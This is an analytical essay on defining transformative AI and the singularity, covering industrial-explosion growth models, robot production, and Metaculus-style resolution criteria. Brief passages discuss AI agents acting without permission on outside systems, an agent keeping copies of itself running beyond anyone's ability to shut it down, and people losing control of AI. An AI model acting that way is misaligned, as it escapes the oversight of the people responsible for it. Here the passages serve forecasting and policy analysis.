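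New technology takes time to affect the economy. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, but electricity barely showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years. To benefit from it, factory owners had to rearrange whole buildings around production lines and change how they hired and trained people. Generative AI spread quickly by some measures, with 40% of US adults using it in August 2024, but it took up no more than 3.5% of working hours.

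Safety concerns further slow the use of AI in the real world. Epic, which makes software for hospitals, sold a tool that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside AI systems, so AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. For example, a program cannot shorten a 52-week drug trial by rewriting its own code. It might persuade a regulator to accept a shorter trial, but the regulator would still have to agree.

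History supports Narayanan and Kapoor on electricity, but how well the comparison fits AI depends on how AI learns. Binder expects AI workers to spread more like newly arrived skilled labourers than like cars or trains, since a firm doesn't have to rebuild its offices to hire someone. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that organisations rely heavily on tacit knowledge, but new employees usually pick this up within months by watching and asking. An AI might do the same, but only if it could remember what it learned on the job. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, which suggests that memory was a real obstacle in 2025, though better AI could remove it.

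### Transformative AI

Some people avoid the word "singularity" and define the event by its effects. Karnofsky's *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence* (2016) describes "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. LessWrong's *Transformative AI* contrasts the term with AGI and superintelligence, which refer to what an AI can do. Under Karnofsky's short definition, a superhuman AI that nobody used would not be transformative, while a collection of narrow programs could be.

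Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”*, reported that most people who came across the definition misunderstood it. The easiest mistake is to assume its threshold is lower than it is. By 2019, people were already comparing AI's future effects to those of electricity and warning that mass surveillance could permanently strengthen authoritarian governments, but *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) places such effects far below those of an industrial revolution.

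The industrial revolution also has no clear start or end. Historians usually place it between about 1760 and 1840, and British output per person grew by less than 1% a year for most of that time. Someone living in Manchester in 1800 could see the mills but could not have said whether the transition had happened. An equally large change caused by AI might be just as hard to date, though it would presumably be quicker.

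Karnofsky recognised that the short definition was open to interpretation, so he added a longer one with three alternatives. The first is AI that could do, without human help, everything human scientists do in developing a technology that then drove such a transition. The second is met if surveillance, weapons or some other technology based on AI became the main driver of one. The third is AI that could perform, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs or more than half of world wages in 2016. This third alternative concerns only capability, measured against a fixed baseline. An AI on a disconnected server could meet it without earning any money, so even the best-known definition based on impact does not always require impact.

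### Who sets the goal, who acts and who can stop it

People who call an AI "autonomous" may mean that it chooses its own goals, that it carries them out without help, or that nobody can stop it. A driverless taxi is autonomous only in the second sense, because the software drives but the passenger picks the destination and the company can take the car off the road. Narayanan and Kapoor make a related distinction between an AI's capability and its power, meaning its ability to change its environment. They accept that AI's capabilities may increase indefinitely, but they think people can limit how much power AI gets.

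Four imaginary systems show how much depends on these differences.

| System | Who sets the goal | Who carries it out | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated theorem-prover | People | The AI | Its operators |
| Adviser | People, perhaps on the AI's advice | People | Anyone willing to ignore the advice |
| Online agent | People or the agent itself | The agent, using software and sometimes hired people | Whoever runs the computers and accounts it uses, if they notice |
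| Robot industry run by narrow AI | Its owners | Robots | Its owners or a government |

A theorem-prover might settle every open question in mathematics on a computer with no network connection while its operators kept the proofs locked in a safe. It would be better at mathematics than any human but have no effect on the outside world. If the operators then published the proofs, the effects could be large, even though the system had not changed. Whether the system has any impact depends on its operators' decision, so impact is a poor measure of how advanced it is.

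If an AI only gives advice, people do all the work, but the results could still transform the world. For example, a government and a thousand companies might follow an AI's plans because the plans keep succeeding. A definition that required AI to act for itself would exclude this case. People would formally be free to stop at any time, but Narayanan and Kapoor warn that people who have to approve every decision tend to approve them without scrutiny or lose out to less cautious competitors.

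A good test of whether people are still in charge would be to plant some bad plans among the AI's real ones and count how many the reviewers reject. Security agencies test airport screeners in much the same way, with fake weapons. If reviewers approve most of the planted plans, they are carrying out the AI's decisions, even if they are formally in charge. Counting approvals would be a worse test, because people might approve 99% of the plans simply because 99% were good.

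The online agent has no body, but like Amodei's geniuses it could work through people and existing machines. It could also move money. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Automated trading probably played a part, and regulators responded with new rules halting trading when prices move too fast. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) discusses cases in which AI agents acted without permission on outside computer systems. An online agent could meet even Manifold's "runaway" condition without robots if it could keep copies of itself running where nobody could shut them down.

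Unlike the theorem-prover, the robot industry's software can mine, weld, assemble and build, but it can't prove a theorem or write a decent letter, so it would never meet Good's definition or Bostrom's. Yet if the industry began with a thousandth of the world's physical output and doubled every year, it would match the rest of the world's present output in ten years. That would surely be a transition on the scale of the industrial revolution.

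A singularity can occur without physical action if it is defined by capability, and without superintelligence if it is defined by physical impact. The "runaway" condition, that people can no longer stop the AI, is harder to check than either capability or impact. Owners can test an off switch by using it, but that may do too much harm. For example, a country that got all its food from robot farms could not switch them off without starving. People could lose control in this sense without any AI resisting them, and the loss might not happen on any particular day.

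### How industry could double every year

Researchers at Forethought, which published *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, use the term "industrial explosion" for the rapid growth of an industry whose machines can build more machines. Today, extra machines are of limited use without extra workers. If AI and dextrous robots could replace almost all skilled labour, machines could extract materials, make parts, assemble more robots, and build new factories and power plants.

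An invented example shows why growth could be so fast. Suppose machines worth $100 produce $50 of goods a year, while $7 worth of machinery wears out. If people consume $40 of the goods, $10 is left for machines. Replacing the worn-out ones takes $7 of that, so the stock of machines grows by 3% a year. Now suppose the machines need no workers, and their owners put the whole $50 into machines. After the same $7 of replacements, the stock grows by 43% a year and doubles in about two years, without any new technology.

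Binder did a much more detailed calculation with the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. The most recent set happens to cover 2017. He combined them with a method devised by von Neumann for finding the fastest rate at which an economy can expand. In a standard version of the model, x lists the output of every industry, A gives the materials each one uses per unit of output, D the replacements for worn-out equipment, and B the equipment and buildings it needs. An economy that reinvests everything and grows at rate g must satisfy:

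x = A·x + D·x + g·B·x

The first two terms on the right keep production going, and the last expands it. Growth is fastest with the mix of industries that maximizes g, so an economy with that mix would produce machinery, materials and energy instead of consumer goods.

Binder found that physical output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years counting construction time. If people consumed half the output, it would double every 20 months. Even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would make little difference. A $30,000 robot doing $30-an-hour work around the clock would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

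No country starts with a fully automated economy, though. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, describes how a country might develop one.

| Stage | What does the physical work | Estimated growth |
|---|---|---|
| AI-directed human labour | People, following AI's instructions | Tenfold within a few years |
| Autonomous robot factories | Robots and other machines | Doubling about once a year |
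| Nanotechnology | Machines that build things on a very small scale | Doubling in days or weeks |

AI direction might raise output tenfold through several changes at once. For example, displaced office workers could double the number of people in physical jobs, expert instructions could double what each person produces, and factories could run for two and a half times as many hours. One commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* worried that the estimate relied on a bell curve of worker quality. If the best workers are many times better than the average, AI direction could raise output even more. But this assumes that instructions can convey what makes the best workers better, and the failure of the laboratories that tried to build a laser from written instructions suggests that some skills aren't passed on that way.

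The figure for robot factories is close to Binder's. The one for nanotechnology is much more speculative, because nobody has built such machines. It relies partly on how fast living things reproduce, and another reader objected to treating this as a limit on speed, since evolution need not have found the fastest possible design. But bacteria double every 20 minutes only while they have plenty of food, and tiny machines would also need energy and raw materials.

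"Explosion" is a slightly misleading word for the robot stage, because if technology stays the same, Binder's economy doubles every year indefinitely, so its growth rate is very high but constant. The growth rate rises during the transitions between stages, when the doubling time falls from decades to a year and then perhaps to weeks.

Growth would also be less dramatic in the early years than the final rate suggests. Binder expects investors to outbid one another for machine tools and builders, so physical goods would cost more at first, and factories might even hire more people. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. Natural resources would not stop growth soon, because mining makes up only about 1% of output. But cheap oil would run out, and an economy that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years to double.

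Tasks that machines can't do would limit production less than they seem to. If people still had to do one task in 20, those freed from the other 19 could switch to it, and production could grow 20-fold before workers ran short. This assumes that the freed workers can do the remaining task, but a former accountant may not be able to repair chip-making equipment.

Input-output analysis has had some impressive successes. In 1945, its inventor, the economist Wassily Leontief, used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and he was within a couple of percentage points. But he was projecting five years of much slower growth in an economy that people still ran. Input-output tables show what industries buy in an ordinary year, not what happens when all of them try to double their output at once. They also leave out the need for planning permission.

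Wars provide a rough check on how fast production can grow. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* looks at shocks such as mobilisation for the Second World War and the surge in drone production after the invasion of Ukraine. In the most comparable cases, production growth rates rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. A similar rise for well-established types of robot would mean that production doubles every 10 to 16 months, with people still running the factories. That makes a one-year doubling seem achievable for a single product. It is weaker evidence about a whole economy, which can't take workers and materials from other industries as a drone factory can.

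### Three feedback loops

AI could speed up its own progress by writing better AI software, designing better chips, or helping to produce more chips. These feedback loops need very different amounts of physical action, so each suggests a different physical threshold for a singularity. The numbers in this table are only examples.

| Feedback loop | Least physical action needed | Possible threshold |
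|---|---|---|
| Software | Running existing computers | None, except that the stock of chips stays fixed while AI research on them increases tenfold in a year |
| Chip design | Making new designs in existing factories | New chips do twice as many calculations per joule as the previous year's |
| Chip production | Building factories, machine tools and power plants | Chip output doubles in a year with no more human labour |

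The software loop could run entirely inside existing data centres. Whether it would speed up depends on the returns to research, but counting robots or factories would not show whether it was speeding up. The right test therefore holds the hardware fixed and measures how much software improvements increase its output.

A chip design, by contrast, has no effect until a factory makes the chip. Turning a blank wafer into finished chips takes about three months at an advanced factory, so each round of improvement would take at least that long with current methods. The energy efficiency of AI chips has tended to double every two or three years. A doubling within one year would be a clear break from that trend, and anyone who bought the chips could measure it.

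Chip production requires far more. A new factory takes years to build, and the most advanced ones depend on lithography machines, which print circuits with light and have around 100,000 parts each. AI could run this loop without people only after it had automated a large part of the industrial economy. The computing power available for AI was already growing 2.5-fold a year in early 2025, with people building everything, so the threshold has to exclude extra human labour.

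Davidson and MacAskill discuss in *When will AI transform the physical world?* why the case for self-improvement is stronger for physical industry than for software. One reason is that two identical factories make about twice as much as one, while two identical researchers may work on the same idea. A self-improvement loop in software could start first and then stall, while one in physical industry could start later and continue. Whether and when a singularity happened could then depend on which loop the definition uses.

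### Hypotheses waiting for experiments

By 2026, physical work was delaying some of the research that AI had made easier. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) studied 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, more than 2,600 specialised AI models, and survey answers from scientists in the US and UK. The scientists said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk.

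*Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) reports that about 44% of the 637 scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection. Of those who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of it checking AI's work.

The survey probably overstates how much scientists in general use AI, because it recruited people through online panels, where heavy users may be more common. The time savings are also self-reported, and METR's first trial showed how wrong such estimates can be. The answers about backlogs of untested ideas may be more reliable, since scientists have no obvious reason to imagine a backlog.

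Science can still speed up while its backlog of untested ideas grows. Suppose a laboratory used to have ten ideas a year and test all ten. With AI, it has 20 ideas and tests 12. Its backlog now grows by eight ideas a year, but it runs 20% more experiments. It may also choose better ideas to test. If one tested idea in ten used to work and AI's ranking raises that to one in four, the laboratory gets three successes a year instead of one.

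*When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) recommends choosing which ideas to test by weighing each idea's plausibility, its cost and how much uncertainty a result would remove. The choice begins before laboratory work, because simulations and calls to AI models also cost money. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes validating AI-generated ideas as the biggest question that AI agents raise for policymakers and science funders.

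Robots could eventually run the experiments as well. James Zou, who studies biomedical data at Stanford University, told Hall that automated laboratories can do only limited kinds of experiment, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. These laboratories can also be extremely expensive. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), Codreanu similarly said that discovery still depends on tasks that AI "may not yet be very good at".

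This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that there are many steps between capability and impact. It doesn't show that the delay will last for decades, because the backlog of untested ideas also gives companies a reason to build more automated laboratories.

### Cars and robots in 2026

Driverless cars are the best test so far of AI that acts in the physical world among the public. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast them with AlphaZero, a program that became better at chess than any person by playing against itself for a few hours. Developers also improved driverless cars through repeated practice, but this took more than two decades because each mistake could kill someone.

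By November 2026, Waymo's cars were giving more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles and found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. But Americans drive more than three trillion miles a year, so those driverless miles amount to less than 0.01% of a single year's driving.

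That same month, on 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept its cars running on city streets. However good its software was, Waymo could still withdraw the cars, and the state could make it do so.

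Robots that handle objects were at an earlier stage. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots, 81,000 four-legged robots and 570,000 robotic arms in 2025. Production was doubling every six months for humanoids and every ten months for four-legged robots, while the much larger market for arms took eight years to double. Control had become a bigger obstacle than price, since the Chinese company Unitree sold a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500. MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025 that general-purpose robots were about as dextrous as an extremely drunk person. By August 2026, according to Binder, the best systems could fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes.

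*Predictions on AI (2026–2060)* (Ren and Khoja, 2025) proposes several thresholds for physical progress. It gives a 60% chance that manufacturers will have made more than a billion general-purpose robots by the end of 2035. These robots must be able to move through unfamiliar places and handle unfamiliar objects, which excludes driverless cars, ordinary drones and pre-programmed factory arms. The date when the total passes a billion depends heavily on how fast the 2025 figures grow.

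| Starting point | Doubling time | Year in which the total passes one billion |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 humanoids a year | 6 months | 2033 |
| 81,000 four-legged robots a year | 10 months | 2036 |

Epoch AI trusts the trend for four-legged robots more than the one for humanoids, because the humanoid trend starts from such a small base. If the four-legged trend continued, the forecast would narrowly fail. Neither trend is likely to continue smoothly through a more than thousandfold increase, and many of today's four-legged robots would not qualify because they have no arm.

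A billion robots would meet the threshold even if most of them stood idle, because the rule counts only the number of robots made. Ren and Khoja also make a forecast that requires robots to do physical work. They give a 75% chance that, by the end of 2033, a team of robots will build a house of at least 1,200 square feet, from the foundations to the plumbing and wiring, without human help. An inspector could check the house in an afternoon, but a single house would show only that robots could do the job, perhaps at enormous cost.

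They also give a 40% chance that civilisation will use more than 100 times as much energy by the end of 2040 as it did in 2025. That would be about 1% of the solar energy that reaches the Earth. If AI caused that increase, its physical impact would be undeniable, but the evidence would come too late to serve as a warning.

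## Writing criteria that settle whether it has happened

Ren and Khoja's rules for a robot-built house set a minimum size, require fully automatic assembly on site and refer to California's 2025 safety standards, so an inspector could check whether a house meets them. Forecasters call such written rules resolution criteria. Writing them for a house is fairly easy, but several careful people who tried to write them for general intelligence found that their wording failed.

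### Metaculus's two questions

Metaculus is a site where people forecast events and earn points for accuracy. Two of its questions have become standard references for the arrival of AGI. The easier one is *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), and the harder one is *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020). Both include a Turing test, in which judges talk to a machine and to people and try to tell which is the machine.

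| Area | "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try hard to expose the machine |
| Language and knowledge | Score 90% on Winograd schemas, puzzles about what a pronoun refers to | Score at least 75% in every subject of a large question set, and 90% on average |
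| Mathematics and programming | Match the 75th percentile of students in the mathematics part of the SAT, a US college entrance exam | Solve 90% of a set of job-interview programming problems at the first attempt |
| Games and objects | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions |

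One "unified" system has to do all four things. It must be able to explain its answers or report on its progress, so a bundle of separate programs doesn't count.

Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives the median forecasts in October 2022 as 2028 for the weak question and 2040 for the strong one. By autumn 2025 the medians were October 2027 and June 2033. Both questions were still open in mid-2026, when Metaculus gave medians of 3 September 2027 and 8 November 2030. The strong forecast was then about ten years earlier than in October 2022, while the weak one had hardly changed.

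One possible reason is that the date for the weak question may now depend on when someone tests a general model on the 1984 Atari game and records the result. Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026) reports a claim by Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, that language models had already met the other three conditions by March. A different model had met each one, so no single model had met all three, though a newer model probably could.

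Critics object that a system could meet every condition without being general. The rule about unity excludes separate programs, but a company could still train one network on exams, programming, conversation and model kits. That network could explain each step and still be very bad at running a shop. A defender can answer that the four tasks are so different that a system able to do them all could do much else. That was a reasonable assumption in 2020, but language models have since become excellent at exams while remaining poor at other things. Traders in Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* put a 76% chance on the objection being right. Very little money was at stake, though, and the market's author will settle it by whether the system that meets the conditions feels like AGI.

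The strong question can also resolve without a public test. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which copies the criteria, lists three routes: a demonstration, a "confident credible statement" by the developers, or a majority vote of Barnett and two experts he chooses. Developers have an interest in making such a statement.

Forecasters don't seem to expect an economic singularity to follow AGI. The median forecast on Metaculus for world economic growth five years after AGI was 7.4% a year, about a quarter of the rate that Davidson calls explosive. Only 35 people answered, though.

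### Barnett's stricter test

Barnett later wrote another question that drops the exams and the model car and relies only on a Turing test of at least two hours. Judges and human participants must all be experts on AI and its typical failures, and must try in good faith to make the machine lose. An AI passes if at least half of the judges rate it as more human than at least a fifth of the human participants. The question resolves on the day someone publishes a credible report of a pass.

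Barnett's criteria are much clearer than "pass a Turing test", and Manifold's *AGI When?*, the market behind that site's AGI countdown, refers traders to them. But the threshold is lower than it sounds, because an AI competing with ten people only has to seem more human than two of them.

The criteria also don't set a minimum number of judges or limit the number of attempts. Suppose an AI has a 30% chance of convincing any one judge. It passes 51% of the time with two judges, because convincing one is enough, but only 15% of the time with ten. If 20 laboratories each run a ten-judge test, however, the chance that at least one reports a pass is 96%, so a question about the first success also needs a rule for counting failures.

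### What Ren and Khoja predicted

Ren and Khoja published their predictions in December 2025, adapting many of the questions from Manifold, to give people who disagreed something definite to dispute. Two have apparently come true already. In one, they gave a 90% chance that by March 2027 AI agents would complete half of the software tasks that take people eight hours or more. *AGI Progress Journal (2026)* reports that METR measured a task length of 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, more than a year early.

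They were less sure, at 60%, that AI would clearly outperform most trained human forecasters by the end of November 2026. That month, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters equal or beat the best people on traditional questions. Equalling the best is enough to meet this criterion, because AI only has to outperform "most trained humans".

Their more ambitious predictions are about events closer to a singularity. They give a 75% chance that world output will double within some four-year period that ends before 2041, and a 40% chance that by the end of 2028 public AI tools will do better research than most professional mathematicians in every area of mathematics. A single niche area where AI fails would settle the mathematics question as "no", which helps explain why 40% is so much lower than their 85% for one excellent number theory paper by the end of 2029.

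### How questions go wrong

Ambiguous terms cause disputes even in questions with long criteria. Metaculus has one about when an AI could build a programming system that writes, "from scratch", a deep-learning program to transcribe speech. Some readers think coding models can already do this, because they can write a short script that trains a standard network on public recordings. Readers who think "from scratch" requires a new network design will disagree. Disputes are worse when there are no criteria. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* reports that Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived" on 6 September 2026. Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions".

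Criteria can also fail to cover a case that later comes up. In January 2026 Cotra gave a 20% chance that AI would write a paper good enough for a leading mathematics or computer science journal by the end of the year. When she scored the forecast in August on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), AI had settled more than a dozen open questions, but several people told her that it couldn't explain its work well enough to write the papers. Her forecast had no rule for good mathematics that was poorly written up, so she called the result ambiguous.

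She also forecast that AI would organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests. She asked two AI models, Fable and Sol, to help with the scoring. Fable's answer was that this had probably happened without anyone documenting it, and Sol's was that it probably hadn't. Cotra leaned towards Sol's answer but wondered whether AI could do it with more effort and money than anyone would spend on a party. Her wording didn't specify whether AI had to actually organise a party or only be capable of it. Such problems are common. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* calls it "hard and subjective" to work out when AI first reached the 32 milestones in an expert survey.

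A proxy is something easy to check that stands in for what people want to know, but it can happen without the thing it stands for. Someone worried about war in the South China Sea might ask whether an incident there will kill anyone. If a warship accidentally ran over a fishing boat and killed a fisherman, the answer would be yes, even though the death had nothing to do with war. The ARC-AGI games are an example in AI. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the model's success on them impressive but "not proof of AGI", despite the name, and expected the model to have problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

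Checkable criteria for AI progress may tend to be met before the events they represent. Cotra notes that she chose her tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI, and other authors may do the same.

Finally, the chosen judge or contest may no longer be available when a ruling is needed. The Loebner Prize, which the weak Metaculus question uses as its standard, has not run since 2019. Ren and Khoja name one mathematician, Daniel Litt, as the judge of their two questions about mathematical research and name no successor. Hadshar reports that in a 2022 tournament the median expert forecaster gave an 85% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2100, the year he would turn 127, that AGI exists.

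Some outcomes would leave nobody to judge whether the singularity has happened. The event can still be well defined: Ren and Khoja's question about energy use resolves "yes" even if humanity is extinct and machines use the energy. Metaculus forecasters put a 1% chance on human extinction within five years of AGI, but this is weak evidence because forecasters who guess too low would never lose points for it.

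Ren and Khoja avoid part of this problem by asking about later opinion. They give an 80% chance that historians in 2060 will agree that humanity had faced a more than one-in-three risk of losing over 95% of its people between 2025 and 2055. However, historians are more likely to exist in 2060 if the catastrophe didn't happen, and survivors can't observe how likely it had been. AI historians may also have become the accepted authority by then, and they might not be neutral about a danger that came mostly from AI.

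### Resolution councils

A resolution council is a group of experts who agree to rule on questions that written criteria can't settle. In 2019 the organisation Parallel Forecast set one up for AI. Its founders gave the example of someone who predicts in 2000 that by 2020 a program will play the board game Othello better than any human after learning only by playing itself. The methods of 2020 could very probably have produced such a program, but nobody had tried, so the prediction was wrong if taken literally. A council could instead rule on whether a competent team would have succeeded.

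Councils of judges can settle questions about capabilities that nobody has tested, and can compare results when researchers abandon one benchmark for another. But forecasters then have to predict what the judges will think as well as what AI can do. In Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, which "industry experts" would decide, one trader refused to bet, saying such experts are biased.

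Requiring a unanimous vote makes the verdict depend less on the choice of judges, but often leaves the question unsettled. Suppose each of three judges has an 80% chance of deciding that a system qualifies, independently of the others. Under a majority vote like the one in Barnett's strong question, the verdict is "yes" 90% of the time and "no" 10% of the time, depending on who the judges are. Under a unanimous vote, the verdict is "yes" 51% of the time and "no" less than 1% of the time, and there is no verdict the other 48% of the time.

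A proposal on Metaculus would use judges less often. If forecasters converge on a probability of 2% or less or 98% or more, the question resolves accordingly. Otherwise it goes to three judges, who must be unanimous. About one question in ten goes to the judges even after forecasters converge, so that forecasters can't safely rely on copying one another.

AI could also judge whether the criteria have been met. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes and resolves forecasting questions automatically. That could save a great deal of work on questions about elections and prices, but using a company's AI to decide whether that company had built a superintelligence would create a conflict of interest.

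### Three draft questions

The following questions are this report's own examples. They rely on expert opinion only where necessary, and all have a deadline of the end of 2050.

The task question measures capability only:

> Will one AI system do at least 90% of 400 tasks at least as well as the best of five human specialists?

The tasks cover 20 fields of desk work, from contract law to chip design, and each takes a person about 40 hours. Before 2029, an independent evaluator pays specialists to do them without AI, then keeps the tasks secret. At $150 an hour, this human baseline would cost about $12 million. The AI gets the same tools as the specialists, up to $6,000 of computing per task and no human help. Graders compare the results without knowing which are the AI's. The data source is the evaluator's published score.

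Developers choose their own test setup but must submit it before the test, because the setup can change a score greatly, as it did on ARC-AGI-3. Each developer gets one attempt a year, to avoid the problem of repeated tries in Barnett's test. With 400 tasks, an AI that can do 85% of such tasks would reach 90% by luck less than once in 200 attempts.

The project question compares AI with the civilisation of 2017:

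> Will AI complete at least 18 of 20 listed projects, without human labour, within seven years of starting them all?

The list contains new versions of projects that people had completed by the end of 2017, each in seven years or less. It could include an undersea rail tunnel as long as the one under the English Channel (which took about six years), an airliner as advanced as the Boeing 777 (under five years) and a vaccine for a disease that has none (the mumps vaccine took four years). Each project has a budget of $20 billion in 2017 prices. The AI may use any machine, building or knowledge that already exists. People may grant permits, carry out inspections and volunteer for medical trials, but they may not design, manage, build or repair anything. The data come from an auditor's published record of payrolls and site access.

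The factory question measures physical output:

> Will world manufacturing output in some calendar year be at least double its highest level in any year up to four years earlier?

The data come from the United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) index of manufacturing production, which adjusts for inflation. The comparison with the highest earlier level comes from the 2022 tournament, where forecasters gave the chance that world output would exceed 115% of its highest level in any previous year. Under this rule, recovery from a slump doesn't count as growth. Even with good wording, the answers were not always consistent. In a survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 3.8% chance of growth of that size by 2070 but only a 3% chance by 2100, even though the later deadline includes the earlier one.

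### Four invented histories

In the laboratory history, a company builds a system at the start of 2032 that can do 90% of the tasks. It lets the evaluator test the system but never uses it for anything else, and manufacturing keeps growing by 3% a year. In the slow-adoption history, the company sells the same system. Firms take decades to reorganise around it, and annual manufacturing growth rises gradually to 8% by 2050.

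In the robot history, narrow software runs factories that build more robots. Manufacturing grows by 3% a year until 2033 and by 40% a year from 2034, but no AI can do even half of the desk tasks. In the halt history, governments ban the training of more capable AI at the start of 2031, when the best system can do 86% of the tasks. The ban lasts beyond 2050, and manufacturing grows by 3% a year.

| History | Task question | Project question | Factory question |
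|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Yes, 2032 | No | No |
| Slow adoption | Yes, 2032 | Yes, 2046 | No |
| Robots | No | No | Yes, 2035 |
| Halt | No | No | No |

The answer to the task question is the same whether AI slowly transforms the world or sits unused on a company's computers. If the company in the laboratory history had refused to let anyone test its system, the answer would have been "no", although the system would have been just as capable.

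The same system might have been able to complete all 20 projects, but it can pass the project question only if someone lets it try. A resolution council could rule on what it would have achieved, but experts have little experience judging whether an untried AI could dig a tunnel. The robots easily pass the factory question but fail the project question because they can't develop a vaccine or design an airliner.

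In the halt history, all three answers depend on politics. Someone who expected AI to be technically capable of everything on the lists by 2035 could have been right and still lost every bet. A forecaster could avoid this by asking what would happen without government intervention, but that question has no answer if governments do intervene.

The next table checks the drafts against the four conditions for a well-posed event that is worth calling a singularity.

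| Condition | Task question | Project question | Factory question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable quantity | Share of tasks | Number of projects | Manufacturing index |
| Threshold against a fixed baseline | Met: recorded human work | Mostly met: someone must judge whether a new airliner is as advanced as the old one | Partly met: the rule is fixed, but the year of comparison moves |
| Obtainable evidence with a date | Only if developers submit their systems | Only if someone attempts the projects | Met, about a year late |
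| Important consequences | Not guaranteed | Likely, unless the projects are an expensive showcase | Large for the economy, whatever the cause |

The factory question doesn't mention AI. Requiring AI to have caused the growth would bring back the problem of dividing credit between people and machines. Leaving out this requirement is reasonable because few other things could double the world's manufacturing in four years, but people would still have to argue about the cause afterwards.

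### Changing one number

How far each date moves depends on further invented trends. For the task question, suppose the share of tasks that the best AI fails halves every two years and reaches 10% at the start of 2032. For the project question, suppose AI would need ten years to complete 18 projects if it started in 2034, and each decade of delay halves that time. Suppose also that someone starts the projects as soon as AI can finish them within the limit.

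| Question and history | Number changed | Resulting dates |
|---|---|---|
| Task question, laboratory | Share of tasks | 80%: 2030; **90%: 2032**; 95%: 2034; 99%: 2038 |
| Project question, slow adoption | Time limit | 10 years: 2044; **7 years: 2046**; 5 years: 2049; 3 years: 2054, after the deadline |
| Factory question, robots | Multiple of earlier output | 1.5: 2034; **2: 2035**; 3: 2037; 4: never |

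The bold figures are from the drafts. Most of the changes move the date by two or three years, which is tolerable for an event that people now place anywhere from the present to the next century. But near a limit, a small change can reverse the answer. With a threshold of 80% instead of 90%, the task question would resolve "yes" in 2030 even in the halt history, a year before the ban. With a three-year limit, the project question would resolve "no" instead of "yes". In the robot history, output grows 3.84-fold every four years, so a threshold of three gives a date of 2037, but a threshold of four gives no date, however long the boom lasts.
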